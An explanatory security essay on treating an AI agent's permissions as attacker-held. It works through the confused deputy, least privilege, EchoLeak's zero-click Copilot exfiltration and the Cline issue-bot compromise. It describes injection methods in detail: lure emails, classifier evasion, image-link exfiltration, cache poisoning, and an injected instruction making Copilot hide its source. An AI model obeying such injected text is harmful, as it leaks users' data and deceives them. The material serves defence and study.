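# Treating an AI agent's permissions as if an attacker held them

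## The assumption and where it comes from

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on someone's behalf, for example by searching a mailbox, opening web pages, editing files or sending messages. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, who can write text meant to make the model work for them. As a working rule, security engineers assume that anyone who can influence what an agent reads can use all of the agent's permissions. The rule has no settled name, but "equivalence assumption" describes it well enough, since it treats influence over what the agent reads as equivalent to holding its permissions.

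Engineers assume an attacker holds an agent's permissions because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions from the wrong person. Taken literally, the assumption is often false, since many hostile messages have no effect on an agent. The reasoning behind it is about half a century older than AI agents.

### Agents, tools and permissions

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to call a tool, a program called the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as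 input for its next output.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model requests an email search, the harness runs it, and the matching messages go into the context. The model then requests the full text of some of them, writes a summary and requests a write to the disk. By then the context holds the user's request and several emails written by other people. Those emails are untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written.

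An agent's permissions are everything its tools and credentials allow it to do, whether or not the current task needs it. If the search tool logs in with a password that opens the whole mailbox, the agent has permission to read all of it, even when the user only asked about last week. Agents often have more permissions than they need. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

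### No boundary between instructions and data

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. In SQL injection, an attack on websites, a visitor types database commands into a form and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

David C, then a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such cure exists for language models. A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as tokens, and it has no mechanism that enforces a difference between them. In his example, a recruiter's system tells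 a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is a prompt injection. It is indirect when, as here, the text is in content the model reads, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system.

To counter prompt injection, developers mark outside content as data, run detectors over incoming text, and train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They make prompt injection less likely, and he recommends some of them, but he thinks it may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is.

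Another difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. An agent also has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, so it couldn't work properly if it were forbidden to obey anything it reads. Helpful and hostile instructions differ in who wrote them and how far they change the task, and current agents have poor information about authorship. Even if a model judged instructions correctly 99% of the time, an attacker could search for ones it misjudges.

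### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of a program misusing its authority on somebody else's behalf. It is a short "nearly true story" about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler write statistics on which language features people used to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

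SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing records. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people might have legitimate access there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every other sensitive file in the directory. The output code was correct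 when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone granted the license.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the company that licensed it. It could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone can trick it into using authority that they lack themselves. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for his output file, and the company gives it one for STAT. The compiler cannot write to BILL because nobody gives it a capability for that file.

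The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical case that closely resembles Hardy's story. A company gives a software-update agent broad write access to its machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

A language model is a deputy that developers can't repair as fully as Tymshare's compiler. The compiler handled the customer's file name at identifiable places in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority there. In a language model, the user's words and the stranger's words jointly shape every output, so there is no such place. This is why David C calls models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an injection, and to consider not using a language model where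 the remaining risk is too high for the system.

### Least privilege

Limiting the impact is an old idea too. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that each program and each user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, so a violation is a sign that someone should review the design. Hardy's compiler violated least privilege because it needed to write only one file in SYSX but had a license to write all of them.

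Applying the principle to an agent is harder than applying it to a compiler. The developer of a phone app knows in advance what the app does and can list what it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on GitLab issue 745. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, it needs only to read. Nobody knows which permissions are needed until the user types the request, so in practice whoever deploys the agent grants a broad set beforehand. Under the equivalence assumption, the extra permissions count as permissions an attacker holds, even though they look harmless while the agent behaves as intended.

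### The assumption stated formally

David C's post supplies the central step. When a system calls tools on the strength of a model's output, he writes, the impact of an injection rises to the worst that could happen from "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). A designer can turn this into a procedure:

1. List every source of text that can enter the agent's context.
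2. For each source, list the parties who can write to it.
3. List the agent's permissions, including those that no current task uses.
4. Work out their reach: everything obtainable with those permissions, including further permissions that someone could gain by using the first ones.
5. Credit every party from step 2 with the whole of that reach.

Let *p* be the probability that a given party hijacks the agent, and *D* the damage that party could then do with everything the agent can access. The expected loss from that party is *p* × *D*. The equivalence assumption sets *p* = 1, so the expected loss is *D*.

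Assuming that an attacker holds the agent's permissions changes which defences count. Suppose a hijacked agent could cause $100,000 of damage and a filter stops 99 attempts in 100. The ordinary estimate of expected damage is $1,000 per attempt. Under the assumption, the figure stays at $100,000, and the designer can lower it only by limiting what the agent can access or do. The designer can also remove a party from the calculation by stopping the agent from reading the source that party writes to. The calculation leaves out the filter because an attacker who can send one email can usually send many. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and defenders notice patterns, so this 95% figure is only a reason to distrust low estimates of an attempt's chance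 of success.

David C pairs his statement with a rule that he credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. The rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. You would not give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model reading that outsider's email should not have access to them either. This follows from the assumption that whoever wrote the text holds all the agent's permissions. If the agent can do only what the writer could already do, holding its permissions gives the writer no new abilities.

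The assumption also severely limits what an agent can do. Applied strictly, it leaves an agent that has read text from several parties with only the permissions that all of them share, and the restriction must last as long as the text stays in the context. Clearing the context would lift the restriction, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

### An email assistant, with and without sending

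Take an assistant that reads a user's inbox, searches the user's files and sends mail from the user's address. The user can write to its context by typing requests. Colleagues can, if the file search covers folders they share. And anyone in the world who knows the address can write to the inbox. The designer therefore credits a complete stranger with the power to

- read every message in the mailbox, old ones included, along with the sign-in codes and password-reset links that other services send there;
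- read every file the user can open, including files that belong to colleagues;
- send any text to anyone under the user's name.

Permissions are more dangerous in combination than separately. An attacker who can both read and send mail can have the user's private messages and files mailed to himself, which is called exfiltration. He can write to the user's colleagues as the user. He can also obtain reset links for the user's other accounts, which extends his reach to services the assistant isn't connected to.

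If the designer removes the assistant's ability to send mail, the stranger can still make it open any message or file, but what it finds goes to the user's screen and not to him. He can no longer impersonate the user or collect reset links. He can still influence the user through the assistant, which might give a false summary, leave out an important message or recommend a payment, and the user might act on it. These limits hold only if mail was the only way to send data out. If the program that displays the assistant's answers also fetches images from addresses inside them, data can still leave through those requests.

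The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, considers a similar assistant and suggests gentler restrictions. The deployer could let the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, so that fewer parties can influence it. The deployer could also limit the assistant's reach by narrowing its access to the inbox or letting it send mail only to approved recipients. The brief acknowledges that the user loses something with each restriction. Meta's Rule of Two generalizes this kind of trade-off into a limit on which powers an agent may combine.

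### A design rule and a prediction

People who state the assumption may mean it as a prediction or as an instruction to builders. Willison (2025), *Living dangerously with Claude*, the annotated text of a talk about coding agents, contains both. On one slide, Willison writes that anyone who gets text into a model "has full control over what tools it runs next". In his note beneath the slide, he writes more carefully that such a person "should be considered to have full control over what your agent does next". The instruction can be good advice even if the prediction is wrong.

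As a design rule, the assumption means that the builder should make the worst case tolerable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) illustrates this with a human customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes lie to the worker, so it uses a computer system to cap refunds. For an agent, such a cap is a deterministic control, a limit that ordinary code outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs. Willison's answer for coding agents is a sandbox, an enclosure set by the operating system or a virtual machine that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. Builders can use either measure without knowing how often attacks work.

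As a prediction, the assumption is a claim about the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The evidence on this rate is mixed. OpenAI reports in the same post that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no figures and has an interest in the answer. It also reproduces an email attack from 2025 that worked half the time in testing. Public competitions and laboratory tests have since measured success rates that vary enormously with the model and the attacker, and none of them supports a 100% success rate across all models and attackers.

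The NCSC post does not make the prediction either. Its statement about direct access concerns impact, the *D* in the formula. David C also recommends marking outside content and watching the logs for failed attempts, which would both be pointless if every hijack succeeded immediately. A cautious designer goes further and sets *p* to one because a reliable lower estimate is hard to get.

### How the equivalence fails in both directions

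An attacker who can only email an agent is usually worse off than one with direct access to its tools, who can see what each call returns and try again after an error. The emailer may see nothing. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows how much this feedback matters by describing an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test its Atlas browser agent. OpenAI trained a model to write prompt injections and let it try each draft in a simulator, which returned a full record of the target agent's reasoning and actions. The model revised its text and reran the simulation several times before committing to an attack. One resulting email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

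This attacker was adaptive, meaning it knew the defence and revised the attack after each failure, and it had better information than outsiders get. OpenAI does not share those reasoning records with outsiders and counts on that as an advantage. Outsiders also have to practise on the real system, where failed tool calls can alert the defenders before an attack works, as David C points out. Treating an agent's permissions as if an attacker fully held them therefore overstates the danger when the attacker has few tries and cannot see the results.

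The assumption can also understate the risk if the designer looks only at the list of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. The same checks are needed for an agent that can read a stored password or edit its own settings.

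An attacker who controls one agent can also exploit the trust other agents place in it. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and over time other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs under the trusted agent's name, which delays discovery, an advantage to the attacker that a list of the agent's permissions would not show. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also warns that injected text can persist in an agent's long-term memory and keep influencing it after the original source is gone, so deleting the hostile email may not end the attacker's access.

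## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant that mainly read still leaked data

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, resembled the email assistant that can read but not send. A stranger could still make it leak company data by sending an employee one email. Researchers at the startup Aim Security discovered the flaw, named it EchoLeak and published it on June 11, 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

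EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, so the victim did not have to open the attacker's email, follow a link or approve anything. The leak happened only when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question and its search for relevant material retrieved the email.

### What Copilot could read and do

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. The model then uses that context to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions.

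Copilot had little power to act. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public documents, that it could not send email on its own. It could draft a message in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it, as Microsoft (2025) explains in a post about its defences.

A list of Copilot's permissions based on its tools would therefore have contained only broad read access and the ability to show an answer to the person who asked. That list would suggest that an outsider who hijacked Copilot could give the employee a false answer but could not learn anything.

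### How the data got out

The attack depended on Copilot's search finding the email. A retrieval system typically cuts long documents into pieces and selects the pieces closest in meaning to the question, so a short email on one subject would match few questions. Aim's researchers wrote a long email that touched on many everyday office subjects. When they tried it, questions on various topics brought it into Copilot's context.

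The context then held the employee's question, internal material that helped answer it, and the stranger's text, which contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The model's answer gave this address as the location of an image. Browsers load images without waiting for a click, so the employee's browser requested the image as soon as it displayed the answer. The request included the full address, so the attacker could read the data in the server's log. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

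Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a less privileged program using a privileged one to reach protected resources, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Here, the stranger supplied the address, and Copilot had permission to read the data that went into it.

### Why the safeguards did not stop it

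Microsoft had put several safeguards along this path, and the researchers had to bypass each one. Restricting Copilot to employees kept the stranger from questioning it directly, but anyone could send email to the mailbox that Copilot searched.

The next defense was a classifier that Microsoft trained to detect prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. The researchers worded their email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and didn't mention AI or Copilot. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect, since injections can use almost any topic, tone or language and good training data is scarce. Business email is also full of legitimate requests, and a much stricter classifier would presumably block some of them.

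A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the plain-text formatting notation Copilot uses. The attacker could have used this gap to make Copilot show a link, but the employee would have had to click it. The filter had the same gap for images, which load without a click.

The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include many Microsoft services, some of which will fetch an outside address on request. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They then found a route through Teams that required nothing from the victim. The browser contacted only an approved Microsoft domain, and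 the Teams service passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

Finally, Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have led a suspicious employee to the email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

The classifier is the obvious example of a safeguard that works only some of the time. The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic, and both did exactly what their rules specified, but the filter's rules missed a link notation and the policy's rules didn't account for a relay. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees". That preference is sound, but the guarantees cover only the routes that people anticipated when they wrote the rules.

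### The display of an answer as a permission

Copilot had no tool for contacting outside servers, but in EchoLeak the browser contacted one automatically when it displayed Copilot's answer, and this request carried the data out. Anything the surrounding software does with an agent's output therefore has to count as one of the agent's permissions.

The flaw's official classification fits this reading. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a public copy of the CVE record, classifies it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that "a downstream component" then uses. SQL injection belongs to the same family. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US standards institute NIST rated it at 7.5, partly because only Microsoft scored the damage as spreading beyond the vulnerable component. Both agreed that the attacker needed no account and the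 victim did not have to do anything.

This adds work to the third step of the procedure, listing the agent's permissions. The designer has to include every program that receives the agent's output and what that program does automatically. A chat window may load images or fetch previews of links, and another agent may treat the text as a request. The designer then has to trace what each of these actions can reach. For example, the seemingly harmless permission to load an image from a Teams address amounts to permission to send data anywhere, because a service at that address will contact any server.

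Such a list is hard to complete. The routes Microsoft describes include images, links, ordinary tool calls and covert channels. For example, if an attacker can see whether the agent called a certain tool, the call itself can reveal one bit of private data, even when its content is harmless.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) described a quick test for this kind of risk in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He counts loading an image, or even showing the user a link, as external communication. Copilot had all three: it searched the employee's files, it searched mail from strangers, and its answers could trigger requests to outside servers.

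The test is useful because taking away any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak, at different prices.

Copilot could have excluded external email from its searches when answering questions about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would then fail by design, though their table of expected effects lists a similar measure as unable to stop zero-click leaks. Their argument seems right for this attack, since an email that never enters the context can't influence the answer. But employees often want to compare a client's email with an internal file. Reddy and Gujral would let them include external email on explicit request, which would again put an outsider's text in the same context as private data for that question.

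Summarising outside mail in a separate context that held no internal files, chats or earlier conversation would also have worked, because it would have left almost nothing worth stealing. Microsoft lets organisations label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which reduces what an attacker can get but still leaves much of the private data in the context.

The easiest way to prevent the leak was to display answers without outside images, outside links, or addresses that a Microsoft service would relay. The model would still have received the email and might have followed its instructions, but the data would have stayed on the employee's screen. Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such reports by blocking the exfiltration route. His list of affected products goes back to April 2023 and includes Microsoft Copilot in August 2024, so EchoLeak was new mainly because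 it required no click.

Closing routes one at a time has not kept Copilot safe. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another chain that exposed emails, sign-in codes and company files after a single click. In December 2026, the EchoLeak team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click chains, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and a sandbox meant to block outgoing traffic failed to do so. Microsoft patched the three chains between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

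The image route is especially close to the original. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the browser's request reached the attacker through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was already on the list of approved image domains that Ravia printed in 2025.

These repeats are a reason to work on the other two elements as well. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said the basic flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Designs such as CaMeL address this by tracking where data came from, and Meta's Rule of Two builds on the trifecta.

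### A proven path without a known victim

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft told Goldman that Aim had reported the issue "before our customers were impacted". According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft's disclosure also described the flaw as unexploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had targeted them.

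Microsoft runs the service, so it was best placed to look for traces, but it didn't explain in its statement how it searched. The attack was also designed to go unnoticed by the victim. Still, Aim's account agrees with Microsoft's, and Aim, which sells protection against such attacks, had no commercial reason to play down the harm.

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a repair in April, found related problems in May and then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack before the fix.

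In the formula *p* × *D*, EchoLeak is evidence about the damage, *D*, but gives little information about *p*, the probability of a hijack. Ravia reports that the attack worked but gives no success rate, and a team with months to study the product was far more patient than most people who send hostile email.

Assuming that the attacker held the employee's permissions somewhat overstates the damage. Someone with those permissions could browse the whole mailbox and every file at will, but the EchoLeak attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The employee's questions determined most of that. However, if the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox, Copilot could retrieve it again for later questions, so the attacker might have collected more over time.

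### Inventory

- Who could write to the agent's inputs: anyone who could email an employee, as well as the employee and colleagues whose files and messages Copilot searched.
- What the agent was permitted to do: read the mail, files and chats that the employee could open, and write answers whose images the employee's browser loaded automatically.
- What an attacker obtained or could obtain: any data in Copilot's context when a question brought in the hostile email. The researchers demonstrated the leak, and there is no known victim.
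- How that compares with what the rule predicts: the rule predicts theft of anything the employee can read, provided the designer counts the display as a permission. The demonstrated leak was of this kind but narrower, while a list of tools alone would have predicted no leak.

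## Cline's issue bot: how a public comment reached the release pipeline

Unlike EchoLeak, the attack on Cline has a known victim. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool whose makers had recently celebrated five million installs. The attack probably began with a bot that sorted bug reports. The bot had no permission to publish anything, so a list of its permissions would not have shown what an attacker could do through it.

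### From the first warning to the rogue release

Cline's developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file an issue, a public message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On December 21, 2025, they added a bot that used Anthropic's Claude to investigate each new issue and write a first response. The bot put the issue's title directly into the model's prompt, so a stranger could write part of that prompt. Adnan Khan describes in *Clinejection* (2026) how he found the weakness within days and reported it privately on January 1. He followed up by email and tried to message Cline's chief executive, but got no substantive answer. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the bot the same day.

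Cline also tried to replace its publishing credentials. On February 10 an anonymous correspondent told Khan that some of the old ones still worked, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all, and that an audit of every release since December 21 had found nothing unauthorised. But someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install packages, so the exposed token still worked.

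At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's security advisory, listed in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), says the only change was that installing Cline also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate and unrelated AI agent. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

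Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked. However, the attacker could have used the same install script to run malware.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. The best evidence is a series of failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between January 31 and February 3, which match the traces of an attack tool that Khan had released as open source. Khan considers the bot the most obvious way in but can't be sure. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* argues that the attacker came across Khan's proof of concept before he wrote about it. If the failures do mark the theft,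 it happened about a week before Khan published his article, so the article didn't cause it.

### What the bot could do directly

The bot ran as a GitHub workflow, an automated job that starts on a temporary machine when an event occurs in a project. Cline let any GitHub user trigger it by opening an issue. The model could run shell commands, read and change files, and search and fetch web pages. The bot's GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the only secret it could access directly was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. A reviewer of these settings might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a stolen key and a large bill.

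Such a review would have missed the build cache, a shared store where GitHub lets a project's jobs keep copies of the libraries they use repeatedly. Any workflow on the project's main branch can write to the cache, even if its configuration never mentions caching. The bot's token could not delete existing entries, which should have protected them. But in November 2025 GitHub had changed its rules for clearing out old entries, and Khan showed that an attacker could exploit the new rules to replace existing entries.

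Every night, separate jobs built and published preview versions of Cline. These jobs loaded libraries from the cache and held the publishing tokens, so a tampered library could read those tokens when it ran.

Cline's preview and production credentials were nominally separate, but a preview token could also publish a production release. The two stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for previews and production releases. The production release job did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but neither precaution could stop someone from using a preview token to publish directly to a registry.

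### Computing the reach

A designer can find this kind of path by drawing a graph. An arrow from one item to another means that whoever controls the first can change or use the second:

```
stranger → issue title → bot → build cache → nightly release jobs
         → publishing tokens → Cline releases → users' computers
```

Let *R*₀ be the set of things the bot can change or use directly. Each round adds everything that is one arrow away from the set so far:

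*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ { *y* : there is an arrow *x* → *y* from some *x* in *R*ₖ }

The reach is the set that remains when a round adds nothing new. For Cline's bot:

- *R*₀ contains the temporary machine, the restricted GitHub token, the Anthropic key and the build cache.
- *R*₁ adds the nightly release jobs, because they load libraries from the cache.
- *R*₂ adds the publishing tokens for npm and the two extension stores, because those jobs hold them.
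- *R*₃ adds every Cline release in all three places, because the tokens are good for production as well as previews.
- *R*₄ adds the computers of everyone who installs an update, with whatever the developer at each computer is allowed to do.

The next round would add everything those developers can publish, and the computation could go on for a long time. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a real case of this kind of spread, in which a malicious package from August 2026 harvested cloud credentials wherever developers installed it and then republished itself on three registries. In practice, a designer has to stop at some boundary, such as the organisation's own systems and its customers' machines.

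The bot's direct permissions covered little more than a disposable computer and one API key, but its reach extended to possibly millions of developers' machines. The real attacker used only part of that reach, through one package on one registry.

Only one step in the attack involves a language model. Khan reports that Claude did what he wanted in every test he ran on a copy of the project, but he doesn't say how many tests he ran. Ordinary programs carry out every step from the cache onwards, so no model can refuse after that point. In the formula *p* × *D*, the bot's judgement affects only *p*, and the arrangement of cache, jobs and tokens determines *D*.

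Tests of the model alone can therefore be badly wrong about systems like this one. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tried 69 ways of attacking agents in live GitHub workflows, and 14 worked. They then used three simulated test environments to predict the results. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks, and the other two missed all 14, mainly because the simulations left out files and credentials that GitHub puts on the machine. AgentDojo also wrongly predicted success for 8 attacks that GitHub's own restrictions had blocked.

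### Other agents with the same weakness

Cline's setup was not unusual. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to the Claude component Cline had used. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues traced how outsiders' text flows through 13,392 workflows that use AI. They confirmed 496 as exploitable, about one in 27, and 343 of these were previously unknown. Only 21 of the 1,033 reusable components they examined had an explicit setting for who may trigger the AI.

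The AI companies' own components had similar flaws. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University published attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Text in issues, comments or proposed code changes could make each agent leak credentials through GitHub itself, for example in a public comment. Only the Copilot attack required the victim to do anything, which was to assign the issue to the agent. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic paid Guan $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

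The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE number, although Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10. EchoLeak got a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install. The lack of a CVE number matters more for the three companies' flaws, because projects often stay on an old version of a component until a scanner warns them, and scanners rely on CVE numbers.

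The repairs were also narrow. Google added warnings to the model's instructions, and Anthropic blocked one command. Guan told SecurityWeek that the Gemini agent's tools had stayed the same and that Anthropic's agent still had broader access than a security review needs. He said the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the architecture. In July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described a similar flaw in GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows that could let a stranger extract data from an organisation's private projects by posting an issue in one of its public ones.

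Better models will help with some of this. Isbarov and colleagues say that the leading models increasingly resist instructions in issue text. But they also found that this resistance doesn't apply when an outsider's proposed code change includes a configuration file that the agent loads as if the project's owners had written it. Each of the four providers they tested was vulnerable to at least one severe attack, although for Google's workflow they had changed a setting so that outsiders' contributions ran with access to the project's secrets.

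Attacks on coding agents that run on developers' own computers can take even fewer steps. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, gives each project a key that can submit reports but not read them, and tells developers they can safely put this key in a public web page. That is reasonable when people read the reports, but a coding agent asked to fix the latest errors reads text that anyone could have submitted. The security company Tenet Security tested this attack on more than 100 real targets and reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, adds that the test code ran with the developer's full privileges, even when the agent had instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable, publicly exposed keys.

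Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even a much lower rate would be serious at that scale. Sentry responded with a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. The filter leaves the agent with the developer's full privileges.

### When agents share files

Sentry's key shows that the danger of a write permission depends on who reads what is written. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) bases a method for companies with many agents on this idea. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

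In Parisel's example, one agent updates a rate feed in the finance department and writes to a queue. A second agent reads the queue and can also read a signing key in engineering. The first agent has no permission to access the key, but its effective autonomy includes reading it.

Sharing makes these sets grow quickly. Suppose a company has ten agents, each with five permissions that the others lack. If all ten can read and write one shared folder, each agent's reach grows from five to fifty. Under the equivalence assumption, a stranger who can email any one of them has the same reach. An administrator who reviewed the agents one by one would see only five permissions and access to a folder for each.

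A large company would end up with too many arrows to examine, so Parisel keeps only those where the two agents' permissions are far enough apart. If two resources first meet at depth *D* in the company's hierarchy, the distance between them is

*F* × 2^−(2*D*+1)

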